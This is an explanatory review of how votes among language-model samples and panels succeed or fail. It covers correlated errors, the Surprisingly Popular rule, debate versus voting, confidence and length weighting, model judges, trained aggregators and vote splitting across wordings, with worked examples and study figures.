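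The formula describes how precisely the panel estimates an average, but which answer wins also depends on how accurate the voters are and whether the wrong voters chose the same wrong answer. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) gives a classical upper limit on the error of a vote between two options, $V/(V + (p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2)$, where $p$ is the voters' average accuracy and $V$ is the variance of the share of correct votes. With 2.18 effective votes, the limit is 21% for voters who are right 90% of the time. For voters who are right 60% of the time, it is 92%, which guarantees almost nothing.

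Two panels with similar effective sizes performed differently relative to their best judges. Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best judge, and on two related tasks the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family contributed more independent information than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel.

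All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, but 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, because the correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which the annotators disagreed.

An unlimited number of correlated models would still make mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a vote between two answers in which each model's error depends on a hidden score with a shared part and a private part. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$ and the hidden scores have correlation $\rho$, the error of the vote approaches

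$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.5, endless extra models reduce the error from 30% to only 23%.

### How similar are different models' errors?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

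| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers matched | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others to anyone who knows the subject. But a shared wrong answer harms a vote whatever its cause. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company and, on HuggingFace, when they had the same architecture. Such agreement was also more common among more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

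In the last section, a Llama model repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. This figure is much lower, but it does not contradict the result here, because it also counts questions that Llama got right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

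$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 65%, of them. If the real models agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of a single answer.)

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Neither study shows what caused the convergence, though overlapping training text is an obvious candidate. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or earlier.

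Ding compared closed models from two companies on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave wrong majority answers to six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to give it in most of their samples. The numbers are too small to estimate how common this is.

### A crowd of five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether pooling models makes answers more truthful in *Consensus is Not Verification*, which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. They used five open models from three families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each question and type of prompt, they drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures, 0.7 and 1.0, and pooled the five models' samples at 1.0 into a crowd of 125 votes.

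All the questions had two possible answers. They came from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training. The researchers tried five rules:

- a plain majority vote
- the answer given with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular the models expected each answer to be
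- the Surprisingly Popular rule, which compares actual with expected popularity

No rule consistently beat a single sample, and rules that helped on one benchmark often hurt on another. Votes among one model's own samples were just as inconsistent. The table shows the percent accuracy of a single sample, on average, followed by that of a majority vote, at a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasting |
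|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 → 61 | not reported | 27 → 29 | 53 → 54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74 → 80 | 63 → 39 | 10 → 12 | 50 → 49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80 → 80 | 65 → 41 | 12 → 9 | 49 → 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 77 | 52 → 28 | 28 → 25 | 50 → 50 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 → 70 | 76 → 77 | 21 → 20 | 52 → 52 |

The big drops on Com2Sense are hard to explain. They require many of the wrong majorities to be narrow. But narrow majorities should often flip when the temperature changes, and on this benchmark only 1.5% did. The way the researchers scored the samples may explain part of the drops.

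The forecasting result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the models' answers contained almost no useful information about these events, and a voting rule can't extract information that none of the answers contain.

The Humanity's Last Exam subset contains only the 35 questions with yes-or-no answers, and the exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models answered correctly. The remaining yes-or-no questions are mostly ones that models tend to get wrong, which helps explain why accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. A majority vote will do badly on questions selected this way, whether or not it works on ordinary ones.

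Two-answer questions are close to the least favourable setting for majority voting, because every wrong vote goes to the same answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe them as the most favourable setting for polling. Their study also included no closed frontier models. It is good evidence that pooling can fail on yes-or-no questions, but it does not show that pooling fails in general.

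The researchers ran two further experiments to investigate why the models agree. In the first, they showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no correct answer, yet some pairs of models matched more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick one letter would not explain the result. The models must have responded similarly to something in the strings. Models can therefore agree without sharing any relevant knowledge, but the experiment does not show how much of their agreement on real questions arises this way.

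The second experiment used 128 problems from each of two maths benchmarks, MATH and AIME, with 200 samples per problem. When the most common answer to a problem was wrong, it made up 65–87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20–63% on AIME, depending on the model. These figures are higher than they would be for errors in general, because a wrong answer can only come first if many samples give it. More tellingly, on 53% of the MATH problems that more than one model got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer.

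The paper concludes that aggregation works in maths because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. That is true of coverage, but it does not explain why majority voting improved PaLM's score on school maths without a verifier.

### The Surprisingly Popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the Surprisingly Popular rule in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

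The standard example, which *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) also uses, asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is better known. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues work through it with these numbers:

| Group | Share of people | Answer | Predicted share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
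| Uninformed | 80% | Yes | 95% |
| Informed | 20% | No | 80% |

The average prediction for "yes" is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 92\%$, but only 80% of people say yes. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule selects "no", which is correct.

To see why this can work, suppose "no" would get 20% of the votes if it were true and 5% if it were false, and everyone knows both figures. Each person then predicts a share between 5% and 20%, depending on how likely they think "no" is to be true. Unless everyone is certain that "no" is true, the average prediction is below 20%. So if "no" is true, its actual share of 20% is higher than the average prediction.

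The argument depends on some people knowing the answer and understanding that most others do not. It also depends on honest answers and reasonably accurate predictions. A group of language models may have no such minority. If the models share a misconception, all of them may lack the correct information, and one that happens to answer correctly may not predict that the others will be wrong.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes, then applied the rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, so the rule itself was right on only about 20% of the questions. On the other benchmarks, the reversed rule did no better than chance. A developer could not simply reverse the rule, because the votes don't show when reversing it would help. The choice of questions probably contributed to the Humanity's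 Last Exam result too, since almost any rule that follows the models' beliefs will look inverted on questions selected because models fail them.

The models predicted the crowd's answers much better than they predicted which answers were correct. Even if those predictions cannot be used to choose the answer, they might still help flag questions for an outside check, as the researchers suggest.

### When mixed panels do better

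A panel of models can beat its average member without beating its best one. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested all 4,060 possible panels of three from 30 models on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. In every panel, the other members correctly answered some questions that the best model got wrong, but only 10% of panels outscored their best model by majority vote.

That comparison favours the single model because it uses the same questions to identify the best member and to measure its score. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the panel on the other half, the panel won 19% of the time. Panels with more shared errors tended to gain less, but much of what common diversity measures capture is the members' accuracy. For example, two weak models can disagree often because both make many mistakes.

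Larger panels can have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some mixed panels beat the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of 359 bioengineering questions, the best five-model panel scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%. The panel included Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a tiny model whose errors differed from those of the stronger ones. The gain is about nine questions, and it would probably be smaller on new questions because the researchers found the panel by searching through combinations on the same test.

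Errors can cancel more easily in numerical estimates, because one model can guess too high while another guesses too low. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs, using 100 items of each kind. In one example, Qwen2 and GPT-4o-mini guessed a person's weight too low and Llama-3.2 guessed too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. Across the tests, the median of the three models' estimates beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Individual models were sometimes more accurate, but none was consistently the best.

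Repeated sampling from one model at higher temperatures brought little benefit in these tests. That makes sense if each model has its own bias, since extra samples estimate the biased value more precisely without moving it towards the truth. Different models' biases can cancel out if they happen to be opposite, but the median of three models that all guess too low will also be too low.

Weighting the models can help when some are much better than others. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested two such approaches, and both consistently outperformed majority voting, though that is easier to beat than the best single model. One weights each model by its accuracy, which must be measured on questions with known answers or estimated. The other is a variant of the Surprisingly Popular rule that uses correlations between the models' answers and needs no answer key.

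A developer with labelled questions can therefore set some aside when choosing a panel, then use them to test whether the panel beats its best member. Without labelled questions, using a panel at least avoids the risk of relying on a single model that happens to be bad at the task.

### Debate compared with voting

In a debate, several models answer separately, read each other's answers and arguments, revise their own, and then usually vote. Any improvement over a single model might come from the discussion or just from having several votes.

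*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. It averaged the results over seven benchmarks and tested debates of several lengths and formats.

| Model | Single answer | Best debate format | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

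Choi and colleagues also proved that, in a simple model of debate, discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. Suppose an agent starts as if it had seen three votes for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads the answer of a peer with the same belief. There is a 60% chance that the peer is correct, which raises the agent's belief in the correct answer to 4/6. Otherwise, that belief falls to 3/6. The agent's expected belief after reading the answer is therefore still $0.6 \times 4/6 + 0.4 \times 3/6 = 0.6$.

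This model counts each message as one more vote, however good its argument is, so it leaves out the main reason to expect debate to help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the initial vote if a correct answer is present at the start and certain other conditions hold. Which theory fits better depends on whether the debating models respond to good arguments.

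Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that debates among copies of a model mostly follow the initial majority. They tested three small models, running debates among three copies of each. When two copies started with one answer and the third with another, and the debate ended in unanimity, the final answer was the initial majority's in 73–83% of cases.

After three rounds of debate, accuracy was about one percentage point higher than in the initial vote for two of the models and showed no clear change for the third. To isolate the effect of discussion, Batra and colleagues also had the copies reconsider their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after reconsidering alone. After twelve rounds on questions where the copies had initially disagreed,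 three debating copies were worth only 1.02–1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70–2.10 for copies working alone.

More discussion does not reliably fix this. In Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues' *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), adding agents slightly improved Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of reasoning questions, but adding rounds of debate before the vote slightly reduced it.

Debate can also make later checks less useful, because a close vote is easier to correct than a unanimous one. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tested this by replacing one judge's vote with the verdict of an execution-based check. After one round of debate, the replacement changed none of the 2,037 majority decisions.

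## Can another selection rule recover a correct minority answer?

Other selection rules can recover some correct minority answers, but to choose an answer with three votes over one with five, a rule needs evidence beyond the vote count. That evidence will sometimes be misleading, so a rule that overturns wrong majorities will also overturn some correct ones.

Some rules take this evidence from the samples themselves, such as their length, the model's confidence in them or the reasoning steps they share. These rules can only choose among the sampled answers, so they can improve on voting by at most the difference between coverage and voting accuracy. Other methods gather new evidence by solving the problem again, running a program or having a model check the solutions, and some can return an answer that no sample gave.

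### Rescues and regressions

Ma and Zhang call any change from the majority answer to a different one an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, and a regression if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy unchanged. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions in $N$ cases, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}.$$

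Correct majorities usually far outnumber outvoted correct answers, so a selection rule that recovers many outvoted answers can lose that gain by overturning even a small share of correct majorities. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measures both effects on the school maths problems of GSM8K. A language model acting as a judge recovered 6.7% of the outvoted correct answers and kept 89.6% of the correct majorities. AgentAuditor, which compares chains of reasoning where they diverge, recovered 65.4% and kept 97.3%.

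Suppose that out of 100 questions, 90 have a correct majority and five have a correct answer that lost the vote. At these rates, the judge would make about 0.3 rescues and 9.4 regressions, lowering accuracy by about nine points. AgentAuditor would make about 3.3 rescues and 2.4 regressions. It would recover nearly two thirds of the outvoted correct answers but raise accuracy by less than one point.

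### Solving the problem again

Ma and Zhang tested overrides of the majority vote on 150 questions from five recent maths competitions, using three open reasoning models and 16 samples per question. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time, so a perfect rule for choosing among them would have gained 9.3 percentage points. But when the majority was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32–56%), so correcting most of the errors would have required an answer that none of the samples gave.

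The researchers compared three sources of new answers: further reasoning by the same model, Python programs that the model wrote to compute the answer, and reasoning by a second model. Each source made eight attempts. The system replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four levels of required agreement. The rows for a second model show averages across three pairs of models.

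| Source of the new answers | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, further reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Further reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing, as expected when the new attempts come from the same answer distribution. In 31% of cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new attempts repeated the wrong answer, and in another 60% no answer got five votes.

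Programs did better, producing 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases when five had to agree, and 2.6 rescues and no regressions when six had to agree. A program can check every case or do exact arithmetic where a written chain of reasoning might make a mistake. In a smaller test, running one model's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict the same programs' output changed no answers. This suggests running the code matters, although the overrides involved only five different questions.

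Programs can also fail to run, or run without errors but solve the wrong problem. When all eight had to agree, two thirds of the wrong votes remained because too few programs gave a usable answer.

A more accurate second model produced the most rescues, 9.0 per 100 cases when five attempts had to agree. But anyone with a better model could use it alone. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 69.6% by majority vote, and overrides from Qwen3-30B raised this to 83.6%. A vote among Qwen3-30B's eight attempts scored 84.0% without the weaker model's 16 samples. No pair of models clearly outperformed the stronger model in the pair.

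Requiring more agreement reduced the number of overrides but did not always make them more reliable. With a more accurate second model, 84% of overrides were rescues when seven of the eight attempts had to agree, but only 54% were when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides covered only five questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence-weighted voting gives more weight to samples that the model rates as likely to be right. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give each sample a confidence score $c_i$. Their best method shows the model its own solution, asks it to rate the solution 0 or 1, and uses the probability it gives to 1 as the score. This adds little computation, because the model processes about 20 extra tokens and generates one.

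The next step turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}$$

Finally, the system adds up the weights of the samples that share each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The temperature $T$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, determines how much confidence counts compared with the number of votes.

In the bike-trip problem from the first section, suppose three samples give the wrong answer, 40, each with a confidence of 0.6, and two give the correct answer, 25, each with a confidence of 0.9.

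| Temperature | Total weight of 40 | Total weight of 25 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 40% | 40 |
| 1 | 53% | 47% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 93% | 25 |

At a very high temperature the weights are equal, which gives an ordinary majority vote. Below a temperature of about 0.74, the two confident samples win. If 40 were the correct answer, the same calculation would replace a correct result with a wrong one, so weighting helps only if the model tends to be more confident in its correct samples.

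Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models on four benchmarks. On average, weighting matched the accuracy of 18.6 unweighted samples with ten, or 46% fewer. When both methods used the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only a relative 1.6% with five samples and 1.1% with ten, which would turn a score of 70% into about 71%. The researchers chose $T$ for each model using a tenth of the questions, so the method needs some questions with known answers.

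The best-calibrated confidence scores were the least useful for voting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If it always reports a confidence of 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated. But all the samples for a given question then have the same weight, so weighting never changes the vote. The answer-letter probabilities that Bahuguna tested had a similar weakness, since they helped identify easy questions but not choose among conflicting samples.

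Voting depends on whether a correct sample scores higher than a wrong sample for the same question. The best method scored the correct sample higher in 62.3% of such pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This weak signal helps explain why the accuracy gains were small.

Later results were less encouraging. Althoubi found no reliable improvement over plain voting in 280 comparisons. A rule that combined six confidence signals also ranked answers no better than simple agreement on the four benchmarks it had not been fitted to. These results may be compatible with a small benefit, because Althoubi used only 1,171 questions, too few to reliably detect a gain of less than one point. Taubenfeld and colleagues used about 17,000.

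Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, tried the same 0-or-1 rating with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. A correct answer scored higher than a wrong one only 47% of the time, so weighting votes by these scores would tend to favour wrong answers.

### Signals from length and reasoning

Long chains of reasoning are wrong more often than short ones in many models, partly because a model that is stuck keeps writing and partly because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, use this to weight votes. If $l$ is a sample's length, measured in standard deviations above the average, its weight is

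$$w(l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 l)}}.$$

The method starts with $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = -1$. A sample one standard deviation shorter than average then has a weight of 0.73, and a sample one standard deviation longer has a weight of 0.27, so two of the shorter samples would outvote five of the longer ones.

The method then adjusts $w_0$ and $w_1$ after each question without using an answer key. It labels samples that agree with the majority as correct and all others as wrong. This is somewhat circular, because the labels are wrong whenever the majority is. The method can still work if majorities are usually right, because it learns a general pattern from many questions and applies it to close votes.

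The length-weighted vote had higher average accuracy than plain voting in three sets of tests, at 58.9% against 57.1%, 73.7% against 71.8%, and 62.4% against 56.7%. Individual results varied, and one model scored 79.4% with it on half of the 2025 AIME competition, against 93.3% with plain voting. The plain-voting figures in at least two of the three sets came from earlier papers, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. But the length-weighted vote also had the highest average accuracy in a fourth set, for which Parascandolo and colleagues ran every method themselves.

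Sakai and colleagues select an answer using both the samples' agreement and the similarity of their reasoning. They draw 128 samples and divide them into 16 groups of eight, each with one vote for its most common answer. A group keeps its whole vote if all its samples agree. Otherwise, it passes part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning, and it passes on more when its samples are more divided. Those groups may pass some of it on again, until every vote has settled on an answer.

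On 8,099 general-knowledge and reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro where the vote was not near-unanimous, this produced 366 rescues and 185 regressions, a net gain of 181 questions, or 2.2%. Accuracy on all questions, including the near-unanimous ones, rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the baseline was a vote among the 16 groups, with ties counted as wrong. Grouping discards information about how divided each group was, and part of the gain may come from restoring that information.

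### Learning to rank the answers

Instead of relying on one signal, a developer can train a small program to combine several. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained one on questions with known answers to rank the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave. It uses five features of each answer:

- its length
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer
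- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- how well the least relevant step in its reasoning fits the rest
- how many intermediate steps its chains of reasoning share

With 99 samples, ranking improved accuracy over majority voting by a relative 6.8% on PopQA (a set of factual questions), 8.0% on HotpotQA and 3.6% on MATH-500. On PopQA, ranking 18 samples was more accurate than voting over 99.

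One of the factual questions asks who wrote *Intensity*. The wrong answer, Stephen King, got 47 of the 99 votes, and the correct one, Dean Koontz, got 42. King was also closer in meaning to the average answer, partly because more frequent answers carry more weight in that average. A rule based on either signal alone would choose King, so a ranker needs other features to get such a question right.

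Rankers trained on one set of factual questions did reasonably well on the other, but much worse on maths. Even on subjects they were trained on, they often failed to select a correct answer that was among the samples.

### Counting shared reasoning steps

Two samples that reach an answer through the same steps might be better evidence for it than two that agree only on the answer. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores answers on this basis. The method takes three samples from each of four models. Another model then splits each sample's reasoning into steps, records which earlier steps each step relies on, and merges equivalent steps from different samples.

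A basic fact's weight is the fraction of chains that state it. For a later step or an answer $c$, the weight is

$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \times \max_{P} \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} W(p),$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the fraction of chains that contain $c$, and each $P$ is a set of earlier steps that some chain used to support it. Suppose seven of 12 chains give one answer, and the best set of steps behind it has an average weight of 0.4. The answer's weight is $7/12 \times 0.4 = 0.23$. If the other five chains share more of their reasoning, with an average weight of 0.7, their answer has a weight of $5/12 \times 0.7 = 0.29$ and wins.

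Across seven benchmarks, this method scored 69.4% and majority voting scored 69.0%, but the method used 4.1 times as many tokens. In 4,857 cases, it corrected 110 wrong majority answers and replaced 91 correct ones with wrong answers. It helped more when the vote was tied, choosing the correct answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random tie-break. However, ties occurred on only 5.3% of questions, and the confidence interval for the gain on ties runs from 0.4 to 16.9 points.

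The method did best on questions about law, science and medicine, with 58 rescues and 33 regressions. Correct chains on these questions tend to cite the same facts and rules. On a set of logic problems, it did badly when the correct answer was "uncertain", with one rescue and nine regressions. Chains can reach that answer in different ways, so they share fewer steps. The method can also reinforce a shared mistake, because a false step that many chains repeat gets a high weight.

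Even if the answer doesn't change, the merged steps can help a person check it. In one study, 18 participants using the merged steps took a median of 3.4 minutes per question to find the main reasoning behind an answer and where the competing answers diverged. They took 5.1 minutes using the vote tallies and the original chains, and were equally accurate both ways.

### Asking a model to judge the samples

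A language model can also read the samples and judge which is right, with results ranging from large gains to harm. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), a judge that read the records of debates between models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model that read the reasoning of several agents recovered 22% to 41% of the correct answers that had been outvoted. That range does not count the correct majority answers the model overturned.

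Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much clearer gain in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*. They had a judge rank the reasoning behind each sample without seeing the final answers, then combined its ranking with the number of votes for each answer. On 81,390 stored sets of samples, accuracy rose from 63.8% for majority voting to about 70.9%, mostly by recovering correct answers that had lost the vote. Keeping the vote count may have helped, since it makes large majorities harder to overturn.

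The judge was least reliable on questions that the original model rarely answered correctly. On those with the fewest correct samples, it ranked correct reasoning above wrong reasoning less than half the time. The judge saw mostly wrong samples on these questions, but that does not fully explain the result. When Ji and colleagues always showed it two correct samples and six wrong ones, it still did worse on questions with fewer correct samples overall. The questions a model usually gets wrong may also produce wrong reasoning that is hard to tell from correct reasoning.

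### Training a model to combine the samples

A model can also learn to read several solutions and write a final one. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B to do this in *The Majority is not always right*. They gave it a maths problem with eight sampled solutions, told it that any or none of them might be correct, and rewarded it when its final answer was right. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model, AggLM, on four competitions. Every method in the table used eight solutions from the original Qwen3-1.7B.

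| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Same instructions, no training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Coverage | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Without the training, reading the solutions was overall no better than voting. AggLM beat voting by three to five points, though each competition has only 30 problems. It also beat voting on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, by about one point on the AIME competitions and by eight and four points on the two HMMT competitions.

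Most of the gain seems to come from learning to combine solutions rather than from extra maths training. When Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same problems directly, its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%. Reading eight solutions and writing a final one also took about a third as many tokens as writing a solution from scratch.

The choice of training problems affected how well AggLM recovered correct minority answers without overturning correct majorities. It scored 46.1% on AIME 2025 when trained only on problems where the majority answer was wrong, and 46.7% when trained on every available problem, most of which had a correct majority. It scored 50.0% when trained on one problem with a correct majority for every two with a wrong one.

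Because AggLM writes its own solution, it can return a correct answer that none of the samples contained. In one geometry problem, all eight solutions were wrong, but AggLM produced the correct answer, 510. It improved on the majority vote most when the leading answer had few votes, and did about as well as the vote when most of the eight solutions agreed.

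## What happens when correct answers are worded differently?

A vote can also go wrong because the program counts different wordings as different answers. Suppose a user asks how long a film lasts, the correct answer is 90 minutes, and ten samples give these replies:

| Answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 4 |
| 90 minutes | 3 |
| 1.5 hours | 2 |
| an hour and a half | 1 |

Six of the ten samples are correct, but they are split across three wordings, so exact matching returns the wrong answer, "100 minutes", by four votes to three. When the three wordings are counted as one answer, the correct answer wins six to four. This problem is called vote splitting. It also occurs in plurality elections, where two similar candidates can divide their supporters and let a less popular third candidate win.

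Drawing more samples doesn't help if "100 minutes" is the model's most probable wording. But splitting votes among wordings can change the result only when no wording has more than half of them, because a wording with a majority would still win if all the others were merged.

### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier version of the problem in multiple-choice tests where a program picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks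 "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is reworded as "U.S. of A."

One remedy is to divide the probability a model gives each option after the question by the probability it gives the same option after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both cases, so the division largely cancels its disadvantage. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

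Competition between wordings does not always change the model's choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns 55% to "whirlpool bath", 35% to "puddle" and 10% to everything else. Even if all of that 10% belonged to other words for a puddle, adding it to "puddle" would give only 45%. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, other wordings could have changed the choice in at most 5% of cases for models trained to follow instructions. But listing the options reduced the accuracy of some older models without that training.

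In a vote, the alternative wordings appear among the samples, so a program can try to merge them directly.

### Putting answers into a standard form

The simplest way to merge answers is to rewrite them by fixed rules before counting. A program might remove punctuation, convert hours to minutes and expand abbreviated names. This takes little computation and is predictable, but each rule covers only the variations its author expected.

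A language model can match some of the remaining answers. *D-Mem* (2026) prompts a model to judge whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing, such as "Jan 2023" and "January 2023". In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to grade maths answers, because simple text matching can treat 2/3 and the same fraction in typesetting code as different. The model agreed with human graders on 95.5% of 200 answers.

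The program has to find an answer before it can normalise it. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026), the program read the model's boxed answer, or the last number in the response if there was no box. Gemma-2-2B boxed its answer in only about 30% of maths samples, so most of its votes depended on the last number, which may not be the answer.

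### Grouping answers by meaning

When answers are full sentences, one approach is to group two answers if each implies the other, as semantic entropy does. The implication has to hold in both directions. "She lived in Paris" and "She lived in Rome" both imply "She lived in Europe", so a one-way test could put Paris and Rome in the same group.

The two-way test can also be too strict. "She lived in Paris, near the river" implies "She lived in Paris", but not the reverse, so the votes for these answers are still counted separately. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks, and the model making them can be wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the resulting estimates noisy and point out that the original work used them to measure uncertainty, not to choose more accurate answers.

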